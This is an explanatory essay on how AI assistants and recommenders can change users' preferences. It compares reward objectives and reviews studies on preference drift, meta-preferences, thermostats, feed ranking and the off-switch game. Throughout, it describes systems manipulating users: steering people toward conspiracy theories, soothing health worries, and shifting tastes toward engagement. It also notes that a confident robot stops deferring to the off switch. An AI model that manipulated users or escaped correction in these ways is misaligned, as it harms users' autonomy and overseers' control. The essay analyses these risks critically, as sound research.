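|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | Each moment belongs to whoever lives through it | Changing the person early can earn higher scores later |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything that happened | People often judge better in hindsight | The system gains by producing a final self who approves |
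| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything that happens | A system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them | It can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | People can develop without the system steering them | It gives no credit for helping someone develop further, and can still favour harmful influence |
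| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but only under policies that leave their development unchanged | Real-time reward seems reasonable if influence is impossible | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, can still be the best policy |
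| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | If one set of preferences is right, the system should follow it | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may turn the person against it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | No possible self should be worse off than without the system | Often only inaction passes |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because it leaves out everything they thought earlier. In Bob's case, a single step is enough, because the system shows him a conspiracy theory and the new Bob gives that step a score of +100. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries until she ate badly and felt content would also score well on final reward.

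Privileged reward requires a state of mind whose preferences deserve to override the person's others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed in 2004 that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A designer could apply the same idea to one person, such as Alice, but would have to guess what she would want, because nobody can ask a version of her who knows more and thinks faster.

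The paper also works out the best policies under each objective for five short examples and marks the ones that seem undesirable, warning that readers may disagree. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives that never lead to a policy marked undesirable. But constrained real-time reward leads to inaction in all five examples, if showing ordinary news counts as inaction, and ParetoUD does so in four.

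### Following the person who would have existed anyway

Natural-shift reward is meant to let people change without rewarding the system for changing them. The system maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{do nothing})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

At each step, the objective averages the scores of every state of mind the person might have been in by then without the system, weighting each by how likely it would have been.

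In the invented household, Tom started working from home in January, and his weight on discomfort changed to 0.40. This would have happened with any thermostat, so a thermostat using natural-shift reward adopts the new weight and heats the house to 20°C for him, while one using initial reward would have kept it at 19°C.

Ruth got used to 19°C only because of the thermostat. Suppose the company adopts natural-shift reward in March and applies it to her alone. The thermostat then uses the weight she would have had without it, 0.80, and heats to 20.5°C. Judged by her current weight, this is 45 cents a day worse than 19°C. If the company had used this objective since October, she would never have had to get used to 19°C.

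The objective can also produce a compromise that fits none of the user's possible preferences. If the designers thought in October that Tom had a 60% chance of working at home by January, the average weight would be 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.32. The thermostat would then be set to 19.75°C, which is too cool if Tom works at home and warmer than he needs if he goes out to work. As the formula stands, the thermostat would keep that target even after detecting that he was at home.

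Carroll and colleagues show that natural-shift reward can still favour harmful influence. Without an assistant, Derek would have kept dreaming of being a poet, so his natural preferences always favour poetry, and the policy that scores best still pushes him into a life he will dislike. Similarly, readers who had never seen clickbait would keep trusting the feed and would rate clickbait highly, so the system keeps showing it to actual readers who have become disillusioned.

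A therapy chatbot faces the opposite problem. If Charlie would never have questioned his unhealthy thought patterns on his own, the chatbot gets no credit for helping him do so. His natural path also includes other influences, since without the chatbot he might spend the same hours on a video feed or with a friend who makes him worse.

### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD allows influence but requires that every possible self benefit or at least not lose. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

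$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\text{do nothing}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here EU_θ is the expected total when θ scores every step. The system then picks a policy that is *Pareto efficient* among those that pass, meaning no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another.

This rule has an advantage over adding up scores. Each self only compares two totals on its own scale, so nobody has to decide whether ten points from Alice in June are worth as much as ten points from Alice in September. The rule works well in Taylor's case because all three selves prefer either career to staying stuck, but it doesn't choose between the careers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting theory might offer methods for sharing the gains fairly.

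The rule is much less helpful to Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. The totals over three steps are as follows.

| Who is scoring | Three steps of doing nothing | One nudge, then nothing | Three nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 30 | −80 | −300 |
| Energised Diana | −300 | −100 | 300 |

The rule forbids any nudge, because each would leave tired Diana worse off than doing nothing. Three nudges would gain energised Diana 600 and lose tired Diana 330, but the rule doesn't weigh gains against losses. The trainer must therefore leave her on the couch every day, even though she had a trainer so that she would exercise.

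A more persuasive assistant could lead a person into more states of mind. The person in each of those states gets a possible veto, so the assistant may be allowed to do less. Some caution about persuasive systems is sensible, but a veto may rest on an absurd belief. If the assistant could convince Alice that doctors were poisoning her, the version of Alice who believed this could veto a reminder about her next appointment.

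The rule also doesn't settle what the assistant should do on Friday evening. Suppose without an assistant she would open a delivery app and order the burger herself. Ordering it for her makes getting the burger slightly easier, which Alice in June would oppose, and refusing hinders what Alice in September wants. The assistant could suggest a restaurant whose burgers fit her doctor's advice, but only if both versions of her like the idea.

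Unanimous approval can also be too weak a test. In the paper's example of the man who drinks too little water, frightening him about dehydration passes. All his possible selves rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, since he ends up drinking more. But the policy leaves him anxious, and he then gives his situation a score of −5.

Carroll and colleagues write that if no useful action passes, developers may need to reconsider whether to build the system at all. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually help their friends acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That is a fair point, but a company applies the same objective to millions of people, far more than a meddling friend affects.

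### What philosophers have made of changing selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether desires we no longer have give us reasons to act. We want some things only on the condition that we go on wanting them. Maya, for example, may want to see a film on Saturday only if she still feels like it then. But a young man may want to become a poet whether or not he still wants to later. Parfit used such cases to challenge theories that treat all the times in a life alike. If these theories count future desires, they should count past ones too, yet few of us think that a man of fifty has a reason to write poems just because he wanted to at twenty.

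This favours Alice in September, whose concern for her health has faded. But if faded desires don't count, she could never usefully commit herself in advance. In June she deliberately asked the assistant to refuse her whether or not her concern lasted, since she wanted it to refuse exactly when she no longer agreed. We also tend to respect the wishes of people who have died, although they no longer want anything.

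Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that someone making a decision should take a weighted average of the scores their past, present and future selves give each option. Suppose Alice in June scores the burger at −8, Alice tonight at +5, and Alice next year at −2. With equal weights, the average is about −1.7, and the assistant should refuse to order it. With weights of 0.2 for Alice in June, 0.7 for Alice tonight, and 0.1 for Alice next year, the average is +1.7, and the assistant should order it.

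The choice therefore depends on the weights, which only make sense if the three scores are on a common scale. Many philosophers and economists doubt that they are. Another problem is that an assistant that can influence Alice could, with equal weights, justify ordering the burger by making sure that she gives it +4 next year instead of −2. Pettigrew was writing about people who decide for themselves, which is very different from a company setting the weights for its customers when it can also change their later scores.

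Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment because they leave out the values and reasons behind what people want. They propose that an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. We already judge human helpers by their roles. A dietitian who set aside Alice's diet plan whenever Alice was hungry would be bad at the job, and so would a waiter who refused to bring her a burger.

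A general-purpose assistant, however, acts partly as a dietitian and partly as a waiter, and people may disagree about which role it should take in a given situation. Most roles also include some duty to respect what the client wants, so we again have to ask which version of Alice is the client. Standards also change over time, partly because people get used to the systems they use.

### Has the person changed at all?

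All of these proposals assume that someone can tell when a person's preferences have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable moral judgements are over several days. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented kidney patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including the years of life they stood to gain, their number of dependent children, and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions.

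When shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split.

This figure combines repeats within a session with repeats on different days, so it doesn't measure how often people changed their minds between sessions. Answers can also vary even if preferences stay the same. Suppose Ana's views are fixed, but the choice is close enough for her that she picks patient A 90% of the time. Two of her answers will then differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If answers minutes apart differed 18% of the time and answers a week apart differed 30% of the time, the extra 12 percentage points would suggest a real change in preferences.

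Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency isn't just random noise, because it was greater for pairs that people found difficult and for people who weighed more factors. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because someone with fixed views would also waver most over choices that seemed nearly equal. The statistical model the study uses to measure difficulty implies the same pattern.

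They have better evidence of real change. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Random wavering wouldn't depend on the time between sessions. But the correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12, so most of the disagreement between models had other causes.

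To test what this means for AI, the researchers divided people by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and by how similar their models were from session to session. Of these people, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 were in the less stable half on both. When the researchers trained a predictor on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The difference was only 5 percentage points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more mistakes than the individual predictors in every group.

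Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer to a pair 80% of the time, no model can average more than 80% accuracy on that pair. But in three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group got worse as people answered more questions after the training data ended, which suggests that the models were becoming outdated.

Keswani and colleagues can't say which individuals had really changed their minds. People who answered consistently tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have been getting tired, which would make the earlier answers the better guide. The least stable group kept using many facts but changed how much each one mattered. They may still have been forming their views, or they may have been answering carelessly.

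| Why the answers changed | What a system should do |
|---|---|
| The person reached a more considered view | Give recent answers more weight |
| Tiredness or lapses of attention | Use a method that tolerates noisy answers, and don't treat the change as a new preference |
| The person has no settled view yet | Keep asking, and wait |

The wrong remedy could make things worse. For example, a system that gave more weight to a tired participant's recent answers would learn from her tiredness. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

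The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and the sessions covered at most two weeks. Views might change more between June and September. But Alice has probably thought far more about her diet than most participants had about allocating kidneys.

### Asking people what they would like to want

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a trashy film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a recommender needs to learn these to tell welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones.

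Their argument counts against any method that simply tries to prevent unnatural changes. In one earlier method, researchers counted a change as natural if the user would also have undergone it with random recommendations, and penalised the system for causing any others. But if Maya is pleased that her music service turned her into a folk fan, the service did nothing wrong, even though random songs might never have had that effect. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them because he feels he is missing out, so a service that protected his present taste would keep him from the one he wants.

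People also care about how they change. Most like to learn from experience or from information they sought out, and dislike having someone else deliberately alter their tastes. So Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it should ask that person before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content in advance. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone listed as a fan of 1970s musicals could say that the interest was a one-off, and the system could then ignore it.

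Consent of this kind would be hard to arrange. Each video might make Maya only slightly keener on games, and she would soon stop reading warnings about it. Asking her about the next six months would be more useful, but that requires a forecast, which may be unreliable and whose wording could persuade her. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender might change someone's meta-preferences first and then alter their other preferences with their apparent consent, though they don't know how easy that would be.

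Meta-preferences may be more stable than ordinary preferences, as Ashton and Franklin write, but they can still change, for example after a serious illness. In June, Alice wanted to remain someone who cares about her health. In September, she may be glad that she has become more relaxed about it. If so, the assistant has to decide which meta-preference to follow, and asking about a still higher level of preference may only repeat the problem.

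### Setting limits on how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from research suggesting that people partly form their preferences by using products and answering questions. If so, any assistant will affect what Alice wants, and a designer has to decide which effects to allow. They propose a system that pursues its best estimate of her well-being, but only through policies that respect five constraints. They call these constraints "meta-preferences" as well, although here the designer writes them and the system doesn't learn them from Alice.

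We can test the constraints on the assistant that soothed Alice's worries.

| Constraint | What it requires | Would it stop the soothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | A person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | Probably not, since she feels less torn than before |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person doesn't reject what happened | No, because she is satisfied |
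| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where they would have been under a comparison policy | Only if the designer sets a tight enough limit |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual mistakes behind her preferences don't grow | Yes, if the assistant misleads her about her health |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When unsure what she wants, the system keeps her options open | Possibly, if bad health would limit what she can do later |

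If the assistant never says anything false, protecting the user depends much more on bounded influence. Suppose Alice's concern for her health is 8 out of 10 and would stay there without the assistant, but the soothing lowers it to 3. Limiting the assistant's influence to 2 points would prevent this. It would also prevent the assistant from raising her interest in cooking from 3 to 6 at her request, because the formula measures how far a preference has moved, not whether she wanted it to move.

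The formula has two further problems. First, it adds up the distance from the comparison path at every step, so a lasting change of one point, measured weekly, uses up 100 points of the permitted total in 100 weeks. Given enough time, even a small lasting change that Alice welcomes would exceed any fixed limit. Second, the cap meant to control how fast she changes actually limits how far she can be from the comparison path at any moment.

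Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave the limits, the measures and the comparison policy open. They suggest that the right comparison for a tutoring program may be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is inadequate if that path already includes discrimination, addiction or violence.

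### Who decides which changes are legitimate?

Neither proposal can remove the designer's values. Kanwal and Tran say openly that their constraints are normative choices. Ashton and Franklin leave more to the user, but a designer who follows them still has to decide when to ask about meta-preferences, how to describe a possible change, and whether consent is enough.

Some outside judgement seems unavoidable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a rule based only on the scores must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it gets one of them wrong if the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs to know whether the conspiracy theories are true or what exercise does for Diana, and then decide how much that matters.

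Some judgements impose less on people than others, though. If a designer decides that health matters more than enjoying food, they have chosen a way of life for Alice. Forbidding the assistant to deceive her, or to profit from a change it hid from her, is also a moral choice, but people with very different ideas of a good life could accept it.

These narrower rules help explain why we might honour Alice's request in June but not a request Bob makes, while a conspiracy theorist, to ignore his later doubts. Alice made hers before the assistant had influenced her, and she knew what she was giving up. If the system used false stories to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, his request results from that deception. But if Bob got his beliefs from an old friend, his request looks much more like Alice's. A system that refused it would be relying on a judgement that the theories are false. Kanwal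 and Tran would allow such judgements about facts, with caution, but not about moral disagreements.

Rules about honesty and consent can also permit too much. A woman whose family taught her to expect little for herself may sincerely tell her assistant to put everyone else's plans first. The assistant hasn't deceived her, and she consents to everything it does. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist scholars who refuse to take such preferences at face value. But an assistant that tried to make her more ambitious without being asked would overrule her based on someone else's idea of a good life.

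Alice's case remains difficult even if the assistant has behaved perfectly. If she reconsidered calmly over the summer, without the assistant's influence, her view in September was formed as fairly as her request in June. There is then a good argument for ordering the burger, since she presumably wanted protection from temptation, not from her own second thoughts. But the assistant has to work out whether she is tempted or has changed her mind, and she would ask for a burger on a Friday evening in either case.

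## Which designs keep a system closer to its users as they change?

An assistant that can't tell whether Alice is tempted or has changed her mind could ask her. But it can't ask about everything, because people who get too many questions stop answering or switch the assistant off. A designer has to decide when a question is worth the interruption, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

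Suppose Ana's train home is cancelled, and her assistant can book her a seat on the next one. If she wants the seat, the booking is worth 4 to her. If she doesn't, perhaps because she is staying in town for dinner, it costs her 10. A question costs her 1 whatever she answers, since she has to stop and read it. If p is the chance that she wants the seat, the assistant's three choices are worth, on average,

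$$\text{act} = 4p - 10(1-p), \qquad \text{ask} = 4p - 1, \qquad \text{stay silent} = 0$$

The assistant should ask rather than stay silent when p is above 25%, and act without asking only when p is above 90%. The second threshold is high because acting without asking spares Ana a loss of 1 but risks a loss of 10. Changing only the loss from an unwanted action changes the range of p in which the assistant should ask.

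| Cost of an unwanted action | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (dimming a lamp) | Below 25% | 25% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 10 (booking a seat) | Below 25% | 25% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 100 (cancelling a flight) | Below 25% | 25% to 99% | Above 99% |

Making an action easy to undo therefore justifies more automation, as long as people notice it. Questions also become more annoying as they add up. If Ana's annoyance at the tenth question of the day is 3 instead of 1, asking is never the best choice, so the assistant should stay silent below about 71% and act above it.

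Now suppose Ana has wanted 95% of such bookings. Acting is worth 3.3 on average and asking 2.8, so the assistant books without asking. In spring she starts to see friends after work, and the chance that she wants a booking falls to 85%, but the assistant doesn't detect the change. Acting is now worth 1.9 on average and asking 2.4, so booking without asking is worth 0.5 less to her than asking first. She may never complain, because the bookings still leave her better off than no help.

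### Why growing confidence ends deference

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a more general version of this choice. In their model, a robot can act at once, propose an action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person can let it go ahead or press its off switch. The robot's objective is whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. U is the value of the action to the person, being switched off is worth 0, and π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action of value U. Compared with the better of its other two choices, waiting gains the robot

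$$\Delta = \text{average of } \pi(U)\,U \;-\; \max(\text{average of } U,\; 0)$$

If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A refusal is then evidence that the action would have done harm, so a robot with this objective has no reason to stop the person from refusing.

Waiting carries no penalty in this model. If asking carried none either, Ana's assistant would gain 10(1−p) by asking instead of acting. That gain is 1 when p is 90%, 0.5 when p is 95%, 0.1 when p is 99%, and zero when the assistant is certain. As confidence grows, even a small penalty for asking eventually outweighs the gain. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 90%, as in the first calculation.

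People's mistakes also weaken the case for deferring to them. Suppose Ana, in a hurry, dismisses one in ten of the bookings she would have wanted, but never approves one she doesn't want. Even a question that didn't burden her at all would then be worth only 3.6p, and the assistant does better by acting without asking once p is above about 96%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. They prove that if a robot is certain what an action is worth, deferring to the person is the best choice only if the person never decides wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates a preference and the robot estimates its value: if the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch working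 only if it is uncertain.

These results assume that the robot's uncertainty is accurate and that the action's value to the person doesn't change during the game. An assistant that learns over months becomes more confident as it gathers evidence, which spares Ana pointless questions as long as her preferences stay the same. If her preferences change, the old evidence keeps the assistant confident. Suppose she wanted 95 of the first 100 bookings and wants 85% of the later ones. An assistant that gives every response equal weight needs about 100 more bookings before its estimate falls to 90% and it starts asking again.

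The assistant could react faster by looking only at Ana's last 20 responses and asking again after three or more refusals. It would detect the fall to 85% in about 60% of batches of 20, but would also raise a false alarm in about 8% of batches when nothing had changed. This requires a response to every booking, so the assistant would have to ask occasionally even when it was confident, much as a music service explores. Each such question leaves Ana 0.5 worse off if she still wants 95% of the bookings and 0.5 better off if she now wants only 85%.

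Asking can narrow the proxy gap, because Ana's answer replaces a guess. It can also deal with preference drift if the assistant becomes less confident when her preferences may have changed. But asking does little about an induced preference shift, because the user will sincerely report the new preference. In March, for example, Ruth would say that 19°C suits her. An assistant that planned far ahead and was penalized for each question could even gain by making Ana more predictable, since it wouldn't need to ask her if she always said yes.

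### Estimating what the assistant doesn't know

A single confidence figure doesn't show why an assistant is unsure, and An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that the right response depends on the reason. If a home assistant estimates a 70% chance that Ruth wants the blinds closed, their proposals would lead to quite different actions depending on why it is unsure.

| Why the estimate is 70% | What the assistant could do |
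|---|---|
| It comes mostly from other households | Ask whether she usually wants the blinds closed in strong sun |
| Her habits are clear, but not what she is doing now | Ask whether she is trying to read |
| A sensor is temporarily unreliable | Wait for another reading |
| Her choices vary and more data doesn't help | Stop asking, and choose whatever is easiest to undo |
| Ruth wants them closed and Tom wants them open | Point out the disagreement, or follow a rule the household has agreed |

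An and colleagues also propose that the assistant go back to suggesting or asking when an established pattern stops holding. It would explain the evidence behind each suggestion, for example that the user accepted it on the last three workdays. The user could then reply "only when I am alone". This would give people much of the intended benefit of exception flagging without requiring them to remember exceptions beforehand.

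*Vision* sets out a research direction and reports no experiment. The hard part may be telling ordinary variation from the beginning of a change. When Ruth starts to leave the blinds open, the first few days look like ordinary variation. If the assistant has already classified her choices as variable, it would have stopped asking about them when a question would be most useful.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built and tested an assistant that learns when to interrupt. They used a language model to simulate 1,000 people, each with a week of activities and opinions about the assistant's offers. This produced about 100,000 training examples, labelled with five kinds of preference: when to interrupt, which tasks matter most, how much the assistant may do without permission, how it should phrase things, and how it should adapt to the setting.

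Training a small model on these examples gave it reasonable default behaviour. It then adapted to each person through *activation steering*, which adjusts the numbers inside a language model while it writes a reply, without changing the model itself. If the person rejects or ignores an offer, or gives it a low rating, the adjustment for that kind of preference grows. The adjustment fades without recent feedback to support it.

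Letting old feedback fade helps when it no longer applies, but fading also returns the assistant to what suits the average person. Suppose Ruth has unusual but stable preferences. She complains until the assistant gets them right, then stops. Without new complaints, the adjustment could fade until she has to complain again. The method also treats an ignored offer as a sign that something was wrong with the offer, although the person may just have been busy.

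In simulation, the untrained model's decisions about whether to interrupt matched the simulated user's wishes 14% of the time. Training on the whole population raised this to 82%, but the untrained model was a weak baseline, since a coin toss would have matched about half the time. Steering the model toward individual users raised the match by about ten more percentage points in activities that weren't part of the training, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable, and the simulated users rated the two versions about equally. Ratings stayed roughly stable over 500 interactions, which suggests the assistant didn't gradually get worse, but they don't show how quickly it adjusts when someone's preferences change.

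The results depended heavily on which language model played the users. When it was the model that had helped create the training data, the assistant's timing matched the users' wishes 88% of the time, compared with 40% and 55% for two other models. Xuan and colleagues therefore use the simulations to compare methods rather than to estimate how well the assistant would serve people.

Thirty-four real people also compared the trained assistant's replies with those of an unpersonalised assistant, but they judged short illustrated scenes rather than living with the assistant. They preferred the trained assistant's reply in 62% of comparisons. Those replies were tailored to invented people whose histories the participants didn't know, so the result mostly shows that the replies seemed more appropriate in general.

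The same people then went through ten scenes with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that didn't, or one that alternated. Those with the adaptive assistant rated trust, comfort and satisfaction higher on average. Each group had only about 11 people, so Xuan and colleagues describe this result as suggestive and don't draw statistical conclusions from it. The whole study took roughly an hour, which was too short for participants' lives to change.

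Xie and colleagues built an assistant to infer unspoken needs. At each moment, it can stay silent, give quick help such as explaining a term, or consult its long-term memory before giving fuller help. It can still stay silent after consulting the memory. They tested it on a benchmark made from data that users had agreed to share, which people then edited extensively. Many language models were good at helping or at staying silent, but not at both, and targeted training improved this considerably. The data are closer to real life than invented personas are, but the benchmark doesn't test whether someone who used the assistant for a year would still want the same kind of help.

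### Schedules that people can refuse

ThermoCoach suggested thermostat schedules and left the decision to the household. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a 12-week trial of the system in the summer of 2014. For six weeks, motion sensors and Bluetooth tags recorded when people were at home. The software then wrote three schedules for each household. All three kept the household's usual temperature but let the house get warmer when it was likely to be empty, and they differed in how long they did so.

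The household received these schedules in an email next to its current one. The first was forecast to save 5% with comfort that would "barely change", the second 7% with comfort that might fall slightly, and the third 10% with comfort that would fall. People could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first, or do nothing. Unlike Ecobee's comfort slider, which came with a default position, ThermoCoach changed nothing until someone chose a schedule.

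The researchers interviewed 36 households with Nest thermostats. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used its automatic learning, and a third, of 13 households, programmed it by hand with suggestions from ThermoCoach. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that programmed by hand alone, and 12.4% more than the group with automatic learning. These figures imply that automatic learning saved less energy than programming by hand. The groups were small, though, so a few unusual households could have had a large effect on the results. Most of the households also included someone with a master's degree or a doctorate.

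Eight of the 13 households adopted a suggested schedule. The clearest evidence that the suggestions mattered comes from homes that had kept one temperature all day. All six such homes in the ThermoCoach group began to let the house warm up at times, while none of the nine in the other groups did. One man, Jim, had grown up believing that a constant temperature was the most efficient. He doubted the suggestion but tried the mildest schedule because it seemed safe. A system that learned automatically could have kept copying his habit without giving him a reason to question it.

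The evidence on comfort comes only from interviews. Several people were happy with their new schedules, and one woman chose the mildest option because her injured husband had to spend the summer at home. Two households became uncomfortable after accepting a suggestion. One worried about its fish, and in the other a woman came home to a house that was too warm. Both fixed the problem by editing the schedule. Some of the households that declined every suggestion had pets or already kept the house warm to save energy. One woman refused to let the bedroom get warmer at night because she was having hot flushes.

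People sometimes accepted a schedule without understanding it. A woman called Liz thought hers worked well, but she kept finding the thermostat at 83°F (28°C) and turning it down. She learned only in the last interview that the schedule she had activated was setting it that high. She suggested that ThermoCoach send a new recommendation when someone keeps overriding the old one. In another home, the chosen schedule never took effect because of an error, and nobody noticed until the last interview.

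Offering a choice can narrow the proxy gap because the household weighs comfort against savings for itself, but only if the options include something people want. All three suggestions were based on the temperature already in use, so none would have given Ruth a warmer house in winter. ThermoCoach also sent its suggestions only once during the trial, in August. To keep up with preference drift, it would have to repeat them, or respond to overrides as Liz proposed.

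ThermoCoach can also change users' preferences. Some participants said the mildest schedule could help them move gradually to a stricter one, and the forecasts of savings encouraged people to try schedules they wouldn't have thought of. Users could see each proposal and refuse it, but they may not have been well informed, because ThermoCoach never told them how much they had actually saved. One participant, Patrick, said he wouldn't believe the 10% forecast until he saw figures for his own home.

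### Ranking a feed by what people say they value

On social media, too many posts arrive for anyone to approve each one, so people have to express their wishes more generally. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, re-ranked people's own X feeds by 19 values from a widely used psychological theory, among them caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. A post's place in the feed depends on

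$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k\, v_k$$

where w is the user's weight for a value and v is the post's score on it. If Maya gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post about a soup kitchen that scores 5 for caring and 0 for wealth gets 5. A post about a millionaire's generosity that scores 5 for caring and 4 for wealth gets 3.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled versions of their feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to identify the one with more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance when the value was not upsetting others.

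In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who changed more than one. Some people who could change only a few sliders found it hard to choose which, and some who could change all 19 felt overwhelmed. The feeds designed by people with access to every slider had an order almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

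These experiments show that people can give a ranking system instructions that visibly change their feed. They don't show that people prefer the result, because participants judged which feed matched the chosen values, not which one they would rather read. Someone can value safety and still not want a feed full of posts about burglaries. The re-ranking also started from posts that X had already selected, so it couldn't include posts the platform had left out.

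Stated values address the part of the proxy gap that arises when people click on things they don't endorse. General values may also change more slowly than an interest in folk music, so the weights could remain useful for some time. But when the weights go out of date, users have to move the sliders, and most of the Californian households never revised their thermostat schedules. The approach also doesn't protect against induced shifts. A year of posts about tradition might make Maya value tradition more, and she would then give it a higher weight.

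A "not interested" button takes much less effort to use than 19 sliders. It lets Maya correct a mistake when she sees it, so it could help with both a proxy gap and preference drift. But the software has to infer what she meant. If she presses the button under a cooking video, she may be tired of the presenter, the recipe or cooking in general, or she may have already seen the video. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that where platforms offer no proper controls, some people click "like" on other posts to push out the ones they don't want, without knowing whether this works.

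Their experiments tested sliders, not this button. A good test of the button would give some users a working version and others a version that hides only the post they pressed it on. Researchers could then count how many similar posts each group received over the next month. They would also have to ask users what they had meant by pressing it, because removing every cooking video would be a failure if Maya had objected only to the presenter.

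### Penalising the changes a recommender would cause

Questions, menus and sliders all rely on the user's answer, which the system may already have influenced. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that a company estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it, and train it to avoid changes that differ too much from those the company considers safe.

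Researchers first train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model uses each user's history to estimate their current preferences, then uses those preferences to predict their next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the software simulates what that recommender would show, predicts the user's choice, adds it to the history and repeats. This produces a possible future for each user, including the preferences they would develop.

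The company then needs a region of preference changes that it trusts. Carroll and colleagues suggest two reference points: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if recommendations were random. They call the second "natural preference shifts". In simplified notation, the recommender is to maximise

$$\sum_t \big[\, r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, r_t(u_t^{\text{random}}) \,\big]$$

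Here r_t(u) is the value of the item chosen at step t according to preferences u. The first term uses the user's preferences under the new recommender, the second uses their initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the second and third terms count.

Suppose a video service has turned Maya into a gaming fan. An evening of gaming streams scores 9 by her present preferences, 0 by her initial ones, and 1 by those she would have developed with random videos, for a total of 10 with equal weights. If the service had left her tastes alone, an evening of cooking videos might have scored 6 by all three, for a total of 18. A service that counts only present engagement would therefore change her tastes to get 9 instead of 6, but the penalised service would leave them alone because it compares the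 totals.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences shifted towards what they expected the recommender to offer. The table gives average totals for the case where the researchers knew exactly how the users would change.

| Recommender | Value by present preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
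| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Counts one step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Counts one step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead moved users' preferences into one small region, where their choices were easier to predict. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty kept users much closer to both reference points. It also reduced engagement, by about 30% for the recommender that planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company might not accept a 30% drop. The sum improved partly because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it.

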